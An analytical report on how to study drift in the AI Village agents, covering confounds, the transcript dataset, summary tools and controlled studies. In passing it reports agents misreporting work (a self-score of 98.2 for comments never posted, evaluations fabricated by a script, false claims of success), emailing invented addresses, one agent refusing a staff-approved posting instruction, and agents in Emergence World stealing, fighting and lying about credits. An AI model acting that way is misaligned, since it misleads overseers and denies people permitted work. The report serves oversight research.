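The same activity can also serve one goal and distract from another. In early November the agents spent most of their time on login and deployment problems with their puzzle game. At least some of that work was necessary, because people couldn't play the game until it was online. Later that month, repairing a script left over from the poverty project kept the agents from working on their blogs. A researcher who counted only hours of debugging might see no change between the two goals, even if the hours spent on the assigned goal fell sharply.

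From 6 July to 6 November 2026 the agents had no shared goal, because the staff started each of the 22 agents on a different task. AI Digest reports that by the end, Claude Opus 5 had disproved about 480 mathematical conjectures and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had built an animal welfare website of 122,729 pages. Researchers can't tell from these totals which agent worked more steadily. During those four months, they could also no longer compare agents doing the same task on the same day.

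### The study of human participants

For their September 2025 experiment, the agents decided to investigate how an AI's personality affects people's trust in its recommendations. Their design had three factors, two with three levels and one with two, which makes 18 conditions. They planned five scenarios for each condition, or 90 versions of the material, which Tekofsky calls 90 conditions in *Research Robots*. Claude Opus 4.1 calculated that they needed 126 participants, seven for each of the 18 conditions.

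AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment* describes four days in which the agents planned the experiment but built none of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet invented rooms and time slots for in-person sessions. In their drafts, the agents also promised participants money and confidentiality, which the agents could not provide. On 11 September the staff told them to stop documenting bugs and start on something they could do with a computer and the internet.

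Opus 4.1 then made a survey in Google Forms, but the other agents could not open the link. It moved the survey to Typeform, whose free version allowed only ten responses, so the staff paid for a bigger plan. On 16 September the staff pointed out that the survey still promised confidentiality although everything in the Village is public, and the agents rewrote it.

Finding participants was harder. LinkedIn, Reddit and Twitter had banned Gemini 2.5 Pro. o3 forgot to declare that it was not a robot when it tried to join Hacker News, and waited an hour for a confirmation email. According to AI Digest, Opus 4.1 emailed more than 25 professors, which brought in almost nobody. Tekofsky attributes most of the recruitment to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wrote to many addresses it had made up and then posted on Twitter. In the end 39 people responded, 31% of the planned number. Most were men between 25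 and 34 with a degree.

On the last day, Opus 4.1 exported the data and found no record of which condition each participant had been in, because no one had been assigned to a condition. The agents had planned to assign people at random using the last digit of their birth year, which the survey asked for, but nobody had built that step. Everyone had received the same survey, so the agents had no groups to compare. The plan would have failed anyway, because a single digit has ten possible values and the design had 18 conditions.

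The agents still had the question about the digit but had lost track of its purpose. Tekofsky attributes this to poor situational awareness, saying that the agents designed a study beyond their means and, when they scaled it down, confused the recruitment form with the experiment. Memory consolidation may also have contributed, since a note such as "survey includes birth digit" would keep the question but not the reason for it. Tekofsky does suspect that consolidation caused another problem that fortnight. Links to shared documents kept failing, probably because the agents had cut them short or garbled them when condensing their memories.

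The study also shows how much judging an agent's persistence depends on its goal. By the eighth day Grok 4 had apparently given up on the experiment and was playing a game, which is what the staff had asked for during the games week in August.

### The therapy week and other goals aimed at behaviour

On 29 September 2025 the staff asked the agents to help each other overcome their recurring problems. This makes September and October difficult to compare, because the goal was to change the behaviour a researcher would want to measure.

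According to AI Digest's *Give each other therapy*, o3 proposed that each agent name a recurring problem, a helpful reminder and a strength. o3 admitted it blamed platform bugs before trying simpler checks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet said it put team harmony ahead of solving problems. The agents collected their advice in a "Mutual-Aid Playbook", but corrupted the document by all editing it at the same time. They also agreed on a "2-action rule", under which an agent tries something else if the same action fails twice in the same way.

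The advice worked, at least for a few minutes at a time. Grok 4 pressed the Enter key more than 20 times without success until Opus 4.1 urged it to click a button instead. Grok 4 recognised a "classic persistence loop" and stopped, but it fell into similar loops dozens of times in the following days.

Gemini 2.5 Pro changed more. On 30 September it posted the same message about waiting for GPT-5 eleven times in 17 minutes, and Opus 4.1 asked what it could do instead. Gemini stayed silent for over 100 minutes on 2 October and for over 175 on 3 October, nearly all of the three hours the Village then ran each day. AI Digest calls the silence productive and a genuine shift in behaviour, though it also mentions relapses in which Gemini repeatedly announced that it was waiting silently.

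An agent that writes "don't announce that you are waiting" in its memory will read that line before every later action. It may then become quieter while its tendency to repeat itself stays the same. If the change lasted, it would count as behavioural drift but not as value drift, because the staff's instruction explains it. Researchers could test for a deeper change in situations that the new notes don't cover. If Gemini stopped repeating chat messages but still clicked the same dead button 20 times, it would probably be following a rule about chat messages.

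In their next message, on 6 October, the staff asked the agents not to track or report supposed bugs that week, so a fall in bug reports after the therapy could come from either the therapy or the request.

Later interventions create the same problem. The memory day in May 2026 changed the notes that all later behaviour depended on, and the June goal of helping Gemini 2.5 Pro was a direct attempt to change one agent's beliefs. On 12 August 2026 the staff asked every agent to check whether its work served its goal, and many corrected themselves. A chart of goal drift would show an improvement that week even if none of the agents would have corrected themselves without being asked.

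### The free-choice weeks

Between May 2025 and February 2026, the staff let the agents decide what to do during at least eight periods, some only a few days long. These free-choice periods are the closest thing to a repeated test. The first four were holidays between goals.

| Dates | What the staff said or allowed | What some agents did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–15 May 2025 | Visitors in the chat | Wrote science fiction together, began planning an event for 100 people |
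| 19–25 June | Visitors in the chat | Set up rotating leadership; Gemini 2.5 Pro spent three days debugging Firefox |
| 16–17 July | No need to follow visitors' suggestions | Corrected T-shirt listings, played a role-playing game that o3 ran |
| 13–15 August | Suggested exploring Twitter and planning tasks for human helpers | Designed a project to collect environmental data |
| 25–29 August | No assigned goal | Played 2048 and sudoku, wrote an AI newsletter, catalogued bugs |
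| 6–10 October | No documents, spreadsheets or bug tracking | Made digital art, a news digest and a bot for NASA's daily picture |
| 8–12 December | Pick something entirely new; clear the inbox as a side task | Corresponded about AI consciousness, built dashboards, catalogued bugs |
| 16–20 February 2026 | Pick something new; don't sleep, wait or monitor | Wrote a handbook, essays and an interactive history of the Village |

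Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro were present for all eight, so the other agents have shorter series. Gemini's record shows why the wording of the messages to agents matters. In late August it chose to document what it called platform instabilities. In October it tried to build a news tool and, when that failed, put together a news digest by hand. AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) reproduces the October message, which asked agents not to work on bugs, so the change of project need not mean that Gemini had lost interest in them. The December message did not repeat the request, and AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025) reports that Gemini began an "Atlas of Friction", with entries such as "The Toast Blockade". The simplest explanation is that the October request suppressed a habit Gemini had throughout.

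The agents did not all follow the requests equally. Opus 4.1 wrote an "AI Ethics and Governance Framework" despite the October restriction on documents. The staff also asked each agent to start every day that week by stating its current goal, and this reminder could keep an agent on one project.

In February the staff urged the agents to keep acting, and the agents produced a lot of work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 joined on 18 February and wrote 52 essays in its first two days, according to the more detailed of AI Digest's two summaries of the week. This output is weak evidence that agents had become more industrious by 2026, because the staff had asked for activity and the agent that wrote the most essays was new.

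Each week also began with different unfinished business. In July the agents learned that they had been selling most of their T-shirts in only one size. AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026) reports that in February a park clean-up had just taken place and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about to leave because Anthropic was ending support for it. Eight agents worked together to preserve what it had learned, but they might have chosen something quite different if no agent had been leaving.

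A fixed question would make a cleaner test. Before new agents meet the others, the staff have them fill out a worksheet alone, which includes a question about what they would do on a free day. In an answer published by AI Digest, Gemini 3.1 Pro said it would write a program for "weird little haikus" or a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that changes by simple rules. If the staff repeated the question every few months, they could keep the wording the same and have the agents answer alone each time. Even then, agents don't always do what they say they would.

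### Hours, rooms, tools and prompts

Some changes affected every agent on the same day. The table lists the known dates of these changes and, for each one, a shift in behaviour it could cause without any drift.

| Change | When | What an agent might do differently |
|---|---|---|
| Working day rises from two hours to three, four and then eight | 18 July 2025; 22 October 2025; by early July 2026 | Make more errors per day at the same rate, or run out of ideas before the week ends |
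| Agents can ask human helpers for tasks in the physical world | 15 August 2025 | Wait for a person instead of trying another approach |
| Leading models and the rest have separate rooms | In use by April 2026 | Repeat fewer of the other group's mistakes |
| All agents share one room | 6 July 2026 | Copy more claims, or stop reading the chat closely |
| Automated reminders to idle agents | In use by May 2026; off from mid-August | Take needless actions, then idle openly once the reminders stop |
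| Staff remove the tool for pausing | Between 15 and 22 October 2026 | Write notes about being idle instead of pausing |

The eight-hour day had probably begun by 3 July 2026. Binksmith gave the length of the day as four hours in June, and AI Village later gave it as eight. On 3 July, Claude Opus 4.7 began writing 1,000 short essays at 9:01 am, and AI Digest quotes its message giving the finishing time as about 4:34 pm, some seven and a half hours later.

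An agent can seem to deteriorate just because it runs for more hours a day. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged one action every 20 seconds, which comes to 360 actions in two hours and 1,440 in eight. If it made one false claim per 100 actions, it would make about four in a two-hour day and about 14 in an eight-hour day. Researchers can correct for this by using rates per hour, but they need to check the hours because sources can differ. AI Digest gives 36 hours for the human experiment, while Tekofsky gives 30. Ten weekdays of three hours make 30, so the higher figure seems to include the weekend.

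On 4 November most of the agents in the Village were posting "idle" notes to memory every few minutes. Some of them may have done this because the pause tool had been removed and they had no other way to wait. But they had also been working on the same goals for four months, and boredom or a lack of anything useful left to do would produce the same notes.

A change in an agent's prompt can be mistaken for a change in its values. In October 2026 Claude Haiku 5.5 repeatedly refused a staff member's instruction to post on delve.town, even after a moderator had approved it. Claude Fable 5 and a human collaborator, Nervli, later found a passage in the system prompt that only Claude agents received, and AI Digest reports that this passage explained the refusal. Binksmith's June description mentions extra instructions only for Gemini agents, so anyone relying on it would have looked for the cause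 in Haiku's character or memory.

A broken tool can also make an agent seem less honest. In September 2026, DeepSeek-V3.2 reported that it had posted seven comments to people who maintain software projects, but none had gone through. Its command-line tool had stopped working without showing an error. This failure explains the missing comments better than it explains the score of 98.2 that DeepSeek had given itself. The score fell to about 30 after Claude Opus 4.8 discovered the problem.

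### Staff messages and approval for outreach

The staff send only a few messages a week, but one message can redirect an agent for months. In late July 2026, a staff member reassigned Claude Opus 5 from making word puzzles to doing mathematics. It had seven disproofs by that evening and hundreds by November. A researcher who saw only Opus 5's output might attribute the change to a growing passion for mathematics rather than to an instruction.

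AI Digest's *Run your own Youtube channel!* (2026) describes a quicker change in a whole group. On 18 May the agents uploaded videos in bulk until the staff told them this was the opposite of the goal's purpose. They then began reviewing each other's videos scene by scene, and GPT-5.5 published nothing all week because of concerns about quality. The agents had become more careful, but the staff had also just reprimanded them.

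On 3 November 2026 the staff told Gemini 3.1 Pro that its Twitter messages were repetitive and asked it to stop posting there and contacting people for a while. Gemini recorded this in its memory as a "CRITICAL ADMIN OVERRIDE" and declared its Twitter campaign terminated. If that note stays in its memory, Gemini may avoid Twitter long after it is free to return. The temporary request would then have caused a lasting change in its behaviour.

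The rules on contacting strangers changed more gradually. After the false emails of autumn 2025, the agents spent part of December on acts of kindness, and some people considered their thank-you messages spam. Tekofsky reports that the staff then prompted the agents not to send unsolicited messages. The approval tool followed during the 2026 fundraiser. An agent has to submit the recipient and the text, and the staff approve the message only if it should be of substantial value to the recipient. Agents don't need approval to answer people who write to them or to contact AI agents outside the Village.

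These rules would reduce the number of false emails to strangers even if agents were just as prone to write them. They could also make an agent appear to prefer contact with other AIs, which needs no approval. Researchers could partly correct for this by studying all the drafts that agents submit, including those the staff reject. A false claim in a rejected draft is still evidence of the agent's tendency to make such claims. But an agent may write a draft for staff review more carefully than an email it can send unseen.

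Agents can learn what to ask for from the staff's decisions on their requests. In early November 2026, the staff took three minutes to approve an email from Claude Opus 5.5 about duplicated results in a research paper. That same week, they refused a request to email a different researcher and advised contacting researchers much less often and only about larger issues. If agents later propose fewer and better-founded messages, the most likely reason is that they have learned what the staff will accept.

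### When visitors lost access to the chat

AI Digest's writers give different dates for when the staff closed the chat to visitors. Binksmith writes that viewers could post from April to August 2025. Tekofsky's review puts the closure midway through the merch contest, which ran from 26 June to mid-July. *Research Robots* also dates the change to the Village's third season, when the contest was held.

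The staff had "re-opened up the chat" by 16 July, according to a message they sent the agents that day, which AI Digest reproduces. Visitors wrote to the agents on 16 and 17 July. The staff must therefore have closed the chat at least twice, which resolves much of the disagreement. Tekofsky's date fits the first closure, and Binksmith may have meant the last one.

The date of the last closure is uncertain. Tekofsky describes the goals from July to September as having no humans in the chat, which would fit a closure when the benchmark goal began on 18 July. Binksmith's account is also consistent with a closure a month or more later. AI Digest reports that Zak posted a working link for the agents on 15 August, but Zak also handled the staff's side of the human experiment, so the message doesn't show that visitors had access. AI Digest's dataset records the speaker and time of every chat message,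 so finding the last one from a visitor would narrow down the date.

Whether visitors could still write to the agents matters most for the benchmark goal and the games week, when o3 spent days scrolling through old spreadsheets and browser history. Its longer detours may partly reflect the loss of visitors if the chat was closed, but if it was open, o3 ignored people who might have corrected it. Visitors were still correcting real mistakes on 16 July, when one reported buying an extra-small T-shirt because the shop offered no other size. They had also talked agents into games and cat videos, so closing the chat could make an agent more focused but slower to notice its errors.

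## What the transcripts record and what they leave out

The Village's own records could settle several questions that the published accounts leave open, such as when visitors last had access to the chat. On 16 June 2026 Binksmith announced in the newsletter AI Village that researchers could apply to use the records. The staff had more material than they could read long before that. In their introduction to Gemini 2.5 Pro's account of the merch contest, they mention scrubbing through hundreds of hours of footage by hand in the summer of 2025, when only four agents were running.

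### The dataset

AI Digest reviews each application. Applicants describe their plans and agree not to identify anyone in the data or train AI systems on it without permission. The table gives the approximate size of the main parts of the data in July 2026.

| Part | Rows | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 233,000 | A timeline of agents talking, starting computer sessions, waiting, pausing and so on |
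| Chat messages | 123,000 | Speaker, room, time and text, for agents and humans |
| Computer sessions | 37,000 | The agent and its stated goal for the session |
| Computer turns | 1.14 million | Each action, the model's output, the tool's response and a reference to the screenshot |
| Memories | 165,000 | What the agents wrote when they consolidated their memories |
| Summaries | 800 | Model-written accounts of days, agents and goals |
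| Claude Code messages | 245,000 | The work of a few agents that ran in a different scaffold |

AI Digest updates the dataset about once a week, so these counts are now too low. If 22 agents each took 80 actions an hour for eight hours a day, they would have added more than a million computer turns by late November.

The memories are probably the most useful part for studying drift. A researcher can compare an agent's notes before and after a rewrite, as Tekofsky's team did with Gemini 3.1 Pro's warning about "context collapse". The researcher can then check the computer turns to see whether the agent behaved differently.

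### Missing and altered material

The dataset doesn't include the exact prompts that the server sent to the models. AI Digest keeps them in separate logs, which it may release to vetted researchers. Outsiders can reconstruct much of a prompt from the agent's memory and recent events, but not the part written by the staff. That part can explain a puzzling refusal, as a few lines of instructions did when Claude Haiku 5.5 would not post on delve.town. Without the scaffold's code, outsiders also can't check how many recent events the server included in a prompt.

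AI Digest has replaced passwords, access keys and server addresses with markers. Placeholders stand in for some screenshots that an automatic check flagged, often wrongly, as containing personal information. AI Digest has also removed images and other long blocks of encoded data from messages. This probably affects the record of DeepSeek-V3.2, which, according to AI Digest, used to send files to other agents by encoding them as text and posting them in the chat. A researcher could see that DeepSeek had sent a file but might not be able to open it.

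The record of the agents' reasoning is also uneven, because OpenAI generally provides only a summary of a model's chain of thought. For models with public weights, such as DeepSeek-V3.2, the full text can be recorded. AI Digest's overview of the dataset doesn't state how complete the reasoning is for each agent. If two agents wrote "I'll make this number up" equally often, a search would find more cases for the agent whose reasoning was recorded in full. The same problem can arise within one agent's record if its provider switches from full reasoning to summaries.

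### The change log

AI Digest asks researchers to read the change log first. The log lists the dates of prompt edits, new and removed tools, model upgrades, changes to the memory system, and arrivals and departures.

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the log could show the dates of two confounds: the instruction to look up a button's coordinates before clicking, and any upgrade of the model in May or June 2025.

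The log can only cover changes that the staff knew about, and a short entry about a new rule may leave out its exact wording.

The time stamps in the data are more reliable for working out the agents' hours than the published descriptions. The AI Village newsletter's FAQ, for example, gives an eight-hour day near the top and a 20-hour week further down. AI Digest also recommends using the time stamps instead of the Village's day numbers, which skip most weekends.

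### Why the summaries are weak evidence

AI Digest tells researchers to treat the summaries as secondary because the model that writes them does not see inside the computer sessions and relies largely on what the agents said about their work. If an agent says it sent 20 emails but never clicked "Send", the summary may well report that it sent them.

This may be why the summary of the merch contest in AI Digest's timeline omits Gemini's T-shirt sales. Gemini had complained in the chat for days, while the evidence of the sales was in its shop. But the timeline also omits Heifer's reply, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 had told the other agents about it.

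A summary of one goal also leaves out what happened later. AI Digest's summary of the day the agents spent helping Gemini ends with the retraction, but according to Gemini's profile, the retraction didn't last.

Summaries from different periods are also hard to compare because different models wrote them. In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote daily recaps that the staff called "so dramatic". Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the timeline entries that autumn, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the agent profiles of November 2026. If the agents seem calmer in the later texts, they may have become calmer, or the newer model may write more soberly.

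### Checking the agents' own reports

AI Digest warns that agents, especially older ones, misread and misreport what happens, and it recommends checking their statements against the screenshots. This works well when the result is visible on screen. For example, Claude Opus 4.1 claimed success at mahjong, but the tiles had stayed in place.

Other claims are harder to check. Gemini 3.1 Pro once reported evaluations of 160 items, and GPT-5.5 challenged them. According to AI Digest, Gemini then admitted that it had no way to ask a language model for the evaluations, so it had written a script that produced them from its own expectations. A screenshot of the results would have looked normal, so a researcher would have had to read the script to discover how they were produced.

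DeepSeek-V3.2 works through typed commands, so it has no screenshots to check. The commands' output is sometimes enough to check its reports. When DeepSeek reported a streak of seven checks on Claude Opus 5's mathematics, it had run the wrong script and recorded a time of 43 seconds; a rerun took 563.9 seconds. But the output did not reveal that seven of DeepSeek's comments were missing, because the broken tool showed no error, so another agent had to check whether the comments were there.

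### Complaints per hour and per message

Even with reliable observations, a researcher still has to decide what to divide the counts by. AI Digest supplies a sample program with the dataset, and its output shows that Claude agents have used the word "genuinely" 2.3 times as much as all the other agents combined. This comparison uses totals, so it depends partly on how many Claude agents there were and how much they wrote.

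The two Gemini agents show how large the effect can be. The activity figures below come from AI Digest's profiles in late November 2026. The complaint counts are invented, set at exactly 1% of each agent's messages.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active hours | 2,038 | 1,166 | 1.7 |
| Messages | 43,181 | 3,330 | 13 |
| Messages per hour | 21.2 | 2.9 | 7.4 |
| Computer actions per hour | 176 | 169 | 1.04 |
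| Complaints in total | 432 | 33 | 13 |
| Complaints per hour | 0.21 | 0.03 | 7.4 |
| Complaints per 100 messages | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The formula is

complaints per hour = messages per hour × share of messages that are complaints

Gemini 2.5 Pro complained in the chat about once every five hours, and Gemini 3.1 Pro about once every 35. Complaints made up the same share of both agents' posts, so the whole difference comes from how often they posted. Someone watching the chat might still conclude that the older agent was far more discontented.

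Counting complaints per message can mislead too, because messages differ so much. Gemini 2.5 Pro's total includes both its repeated announcements that it would wait and the chapters of fiction it pasted into the chat, and by 6 November it had also written more than 4,400 poems. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 messages an agent sends in a month are complaints, or 10%. If it sends 4,000 extra messages containing poems the next month, for a total of 5,000, and still sends 100 complaints, the share drops to 2%.

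The averages also hide large changes over time. A chart on Gemini 2.5 Pro's profile page shows it posting only 1.6 messages an hour, against 7.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the reverse of their order in the averages. AI Digest does not state what period the chart covers, but it is probably before 17 July 2026, because the chart leaves out Kimi K3, which joined that day. Gemini 2.5 Pro must have posted most of its messages outside that period.

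A better measure would be how often an agent complains when it has something to complain about. A researcher could use the screenshots to find clicks that had no effect, then calculate how often each agent blamed a bug for them. This would compare how the agents respond to the same problem, regardless of how much each one writes.

### Unequal hours and a text-only agent

Time in the Village is also an uneven measure. Claude Opus 4 had only 220 active hours before it left in September 2025, according to AI Digest. Suppose every agent has the same small chance of a serious breakdown, on average one in 500 hours. The chance of seeing at least one is

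1 − e^(−hours/500)

This gives 36% for Opus 4 and 98% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The breakdown would seem typical of agents that stay a long time, even though every agent was equally likely to have one in any given hour.

Longer working days distort a single agent's record in the same way. At this breakdown rate, an agent that works 21 days in a month has an 8% chance of at least one breakdown if it works two hours a day and a 29% chance if it works eight.

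The amount of recorded work per hour also varies between agents. AI Digest lists 80 computer actions an hour for Claude Opus 4.7, less than half the rate of either Gemini agent. According to AI Digest's *Kimi K3*, that agent sent 216 messages in 541 hours, or one every two and a half hours, so a researcher who read only the chat would learn very little about it.

Even two agents running the same model can have very different message and action counts. Claude Opus 4.5 averages 6 messages and 117 computer actions an hour in the usual scaffold, according to AI Digest. AI Digest's *Opus 4.5 (Claude Code)* reports 11 messages and 32 actions an hour for a copy of the model in another scaffold. The dataset stores much of the copy's work in separate tables, so its lower action count doesn't mean it did less work.

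DeepSeek-V3.2 distorts comparisons differently, because it uses only text and can't misclick. If ten agents each blame a bug for five misclicks a week, the average is 5. When a text-only agent joins, the average falls to about 4.5, even though the first ten behave as before. Error rates per action are also hard to compare, because one typed command may replace a dozen clicks.

The same problem can affect one agent over time. By November 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro's memory described a command-line-only workflow, which Gemini had adopted after its graphical interface failed. If Gemini complained less about buttons after that change, this would be weak evidence that it had stopped blaming them for its own mistakes, because it would no longer be using them.

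### How striking episodes become the story

Most people know the Village through its strangest moments. In announcing the dataset, AI Village acknowledged that its small staff can report only a small part of what happens. AI Digest also publishes the month's "best threads". Outside observers are similarly selective. Kozobarich and Horwitz, for example, watched the agents partly for research and partly for fun.

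This can uncover behaviour worth studying, but it is a poor way to estimate how common that behaviour is. In her review of 2025, Tekofsky characterises that spring's models as inventing contact lists, abandoning goals for spreadsheets, and despairing. The best-known examples of invented contact lists and abandoned goals come from o3, and the best-known example of despair comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Tekofsky had earlier described Claude 3.7 Sonnet, another model from that spring, as always on task.

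*AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident* acknowledges a similar weakness. After the incident, the staff searched for observations that matched it. With more than a million computer turns to search, they could probably find a parallel for almost any incident. To show that the Village had predicted this one, they would also need to count the alarming patterns that had no counterpart at OpenAI.

The staff now choose the strangest event of the month from about 27 times as much running time as in April 2025, so the highlights can become more extreme even if the agents don't change.

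Choosing an agent at its worst can also exaggerate its recovery. If an agent's complaints vary from week to week, a milder week will tend to follow an unusually bad one, even if nobody intervenes. The staff organised help for Gemini 2.5 Pro when its beliefs had become especially extreme, so some of the later improvement might have happened anyway. Such variation doesn't explain why Gemini changed its mind within minutes of running the network tests.

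In its announcement, AI Village asks researchers to send uninteresting or null findings by private message so that others can avoid dead ends. Anyone relying on published studies would still see mostly the analyses that found something.

### Tools for reading long transcripts

The dataset is too large for anyone to read in full, so researchers use language models to search it. AI Village recommends Anthropic's Claude Code for this and suggests asking it to check "your pet theories". This is risky because a model asked to find examples of despair will find some, and the researcher may then keep adjusting the question until the answer looks interesting.

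*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that limits this freedom. The researcher first defines a fixed set of categories. A language model then divides the entire run into consecutive phases and assigns each one a category, so dull stretches are included as well as dramatic ones. Each label links to the part of the transcript it describes, and the tool records the settings and the model's decisions.

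Pilditch and colleagues tried it on a research project by a Claude Opus 4.7 agent and its 79 sub-agents, which together produced about 13 million tokens (pieces of text). The agent spent much of its effort on operations and writing the manuscript, and did little sustained work on hypotheses. Someone who read only the finished paper could easily have missed this.

Transect also marks where an agent's context is shortened. A similar timeline for the Village could show whether false claims in the outreach emails began just after memory consolidation. Researchers would first have to convert the data, because Transect reads only certain log formats. They would also need to treat the stated goal of a computer session with caution, since an agent may not do what it planned.

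*TerraLingua* (2026), a study of groups of language-model agents, uses a different safeguard. The model that annotates an agent's history must support each label with an exact quotation or leave the label out, and must rate its confidence from 0 to 10. This prevents the annotator from inventing evidence, but an accurate quotation can still contain an agent's false claim. The annotator must also merge similar events, so it might combine hundreds of Gemini's messages about waiting into one entry. That would suit a biography but make it impossible to calculate how often Gemini sent such messages.

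For *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), including Tekofsky, had an agent publish an iPhone app. When they analysed its logs, they found that it had invented a phone number for Apple's review process. They warn that no single pass through such logs is certain to find every important behaviour, and recommend publishing the logs so that others can look too.

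Asking several models to label the same passage, or one model several times, shows how consistent the labels are. But Pilditch and colleagues point out that agreement doesn't make a label correct, because the models may share a mistake. People have to label some of the material themselves to test for shared mistakes.

Researchers studying drift should measure the labelling model's accuracy separately for early and late records. Suppose an agent makes ten false claims every week, but they become harder to recognise as its memory fills with plausible detail. If the model detects nine out of ten in the first month and six out of ten in the twelfth, the agent will appear to have become more honest. Researchers could detect this error by taking a random sample of sessions from each month, removing the dates, checking the agent's claims by hand, and comparing their results with the model's labels.

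## Second copies, reruns and controlled studies

Even an accurate record of what an agent did can't show what it would have done with a different memory or different colleagues. To find out, researchers need a second copy of the agent, or a rerun of the same goal, with one thing changed. The Village's staff have made a few such comparisons, and other researchers ran much larger ones in 2026.

### The second Claude Opus 4.5

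On 26 January 2026, a second Claude Opus 4.5 joined the Village, two months after the first. It had its own memory and ran in a scaffold based on Claude Code. Binksmith says the staff wanted to know whether the Village's usual scaffold was limiting the models. They noticed no major difference in competence over four months and concluded that the usual scaffold probably wasn't limiting them. The comparison used one copy in each scaffold, and AI Digest has not published the tasks or success rates behind the conclusion.

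The two agents worked differently. According to AI Digest, the second copy worked mostly by typed command. In a competition to report breaking news, it wrote scripts that collected notices from the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and went from 2,700 "stories" to more than 400,000 within days. It also received tasks from other agents more often than it handed them out, while the first copy did the reverse. Neither difference can be traced to the scaffold or the memory alone, because both had changed. The second copy also had an unusual handicap, because for weeks other agents could not see the code changes it proposed on GitHub, and it had to ask them to repost its work.

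A habit both copies shared is easier to interpret. In May and June the first copy began writing thousands of numbered "fragments" a day. It later automated 75,000 arithmetic games a day, until a staff member told it that these counted for almost nothing. Both copies had tried to reach a huge count despite having different scaffolds and memories, which suggests that the tendency comes from the model. But the first copy had probably read the second one's announcements in the chat months earlier and may have got the idea from them.

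The comparison is weak evidence about values, because two equally competent agents can differ in how honestly they report their work. In the sabotage games, the first copy lied about its role, got caught and confessed. The second hid a "Cockatrice", a mythical creature associated with eggs, in the shared program without anyone noticing. After the game, it admitted this and added the word to the forbidden list. The rules required saboteurs to hide what they were doing, so neither episode shows how the agents would treat a charity or a journalist.

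### Single agents and the games rerun

Tekofsky's team has also given Village goals to single agents, in what her review of 2025 calls "a few experiments". She reports that one agent was typically about as effective as the whole Village, but doesn't give the number of runs, the goals, the models or the measure of effectiveness.

Running an agent alone removes the influence of the others. The result suggests that the group added little overall, though its good and bad effects may have cancelled out. Working in a group led the agents to spend eight hours on o3's imaginary contact list, but it also helped some of them find easier games. If the single agents started with empty memories, the comparison also removed their history, so it could not separate the effect of history from the effect of the group.

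The games rerun removed only the sharing of information in the chat, and each agent then stuck with its first game. Tekofsky again mentions "experiments" but doesn't publish how many there were or what the agents scored.

The result fits part of the original week. According to Binksmith, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried chess, solitaire, sudoku and Minesweeper before it followed Claude Opus 4 to the number puzzle 2048. Its best score there was 3,076, against Opus 4's 3,036. Other agents fit less well. GPT-5 played only Minesweeper, although it could read the chat. Gemini 2.5 Pro tried more than 19 games, mostly because it kept declaring them broken, and it would have had reason to do the same without a chat. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet had left four games before copying another agent. If the agents in the rerun never switched, something else may have differed too, such as the models or their memories.

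Binksmith also describes an accidental experiment on one agent's memory. The staff had told Gemini 2.5 Pro to assume by default that a failure was its own mistake, and Gemini did better while this note stood at the top of its memory. After many rewrites the note had lost that meaning, and Gemini was again seeing bugs everywhere. The relapse is what one would expect if the note had caused the improvement. But Gemini's goals had also changed in the meantime, so a proper test would restore the note in some copies of Gemini and leave it out of others.

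### Thirteen copies with the same start

Cloos, Norelli and colleagues at MIT (2026) have since run that kind of test on another model. In *Is this machine playing?*, they put 13 copies of Claude Opus 4.7 on separate, identical simulated islands for 30 hours. The prompt described the agent as curious but set no task. Every hour the session ended and the objects on the island returned to their places, but the agent kept its notes, much as a Village agent keeps its memory after consolidation.

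The copies developed different habits. Eight recorded that they had climbed the island's highest point. One never stepped onto a raised platform and drew a figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions. Tekofsky had asked whether a fresh Gemini would come to blame bugs as the first one did. The island results can't resolve this for Gemini, but they show that copies of one model can settle into different routines even with the same scaffold and starting point.

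The researchers then gave each of the 13 agents four one-hour tasks and compared them with 13 copies that had blank memories. In one task, the agents with notes put an average of 10.3 objects on the highest point, while the copies averaged 3.5. The agents and their copies had the same weights, so the notes must have caused the difference.

Cloos and colleagues tested which notes mattered by erasing single pieces of knowledge from three agents' memories and running each version five times per task. One agent had learned to make extra blocks by throwing a rock hard enough. Without that knowledge, it built two towers on average instead of six, while its scores on the other three tasks didn't change significantly. Another agent had wrongly noted that placing blocks was not a reliable way to stack them, and it built taller towers after the researchers deleted that note.

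This strongly supports Tekofsky's explanation of Gemini's imaginary bugs, that a false belief persists because the agent keeps reading it. It is not evidence of value drift, because the edits changed what the agents knew how to do, and the researchers did not test whether 30 hours of notes made an agent less honest or less willing to follow instructions.

### The same rules in five worlds

Unlike the island study, where agents lived alone, *Emergence World* studies how the same model behaves around different agents. It had four single-model towns and one mixed town, which ran for 15 days. The agents could work, vote, make friends, steal, punch one another and burn down buildings, although the rules prohibited theft, violence, arson and deception. Agents that ran out of energy died.

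The table shows how each model fared in the town it had to itself and how often it committed a crime (a punch, a theft or an act of arson) there and in the mixed town. The last column counts agents' false claims to have run out of credits, the local currency. The researchers checked these claims against the accounts.

| Model | Alive after 15 days | Crimes per 100 actions, own town | Crimes per 100 actions, mixed town | False claims about credits, own town |
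|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0.04 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 4.6 | 0.4 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |

The researchers ran each set-up several times and report that the broad outcome was consistent, but these figures come from one run per town. They also chose cheaper models rather than each company's best.

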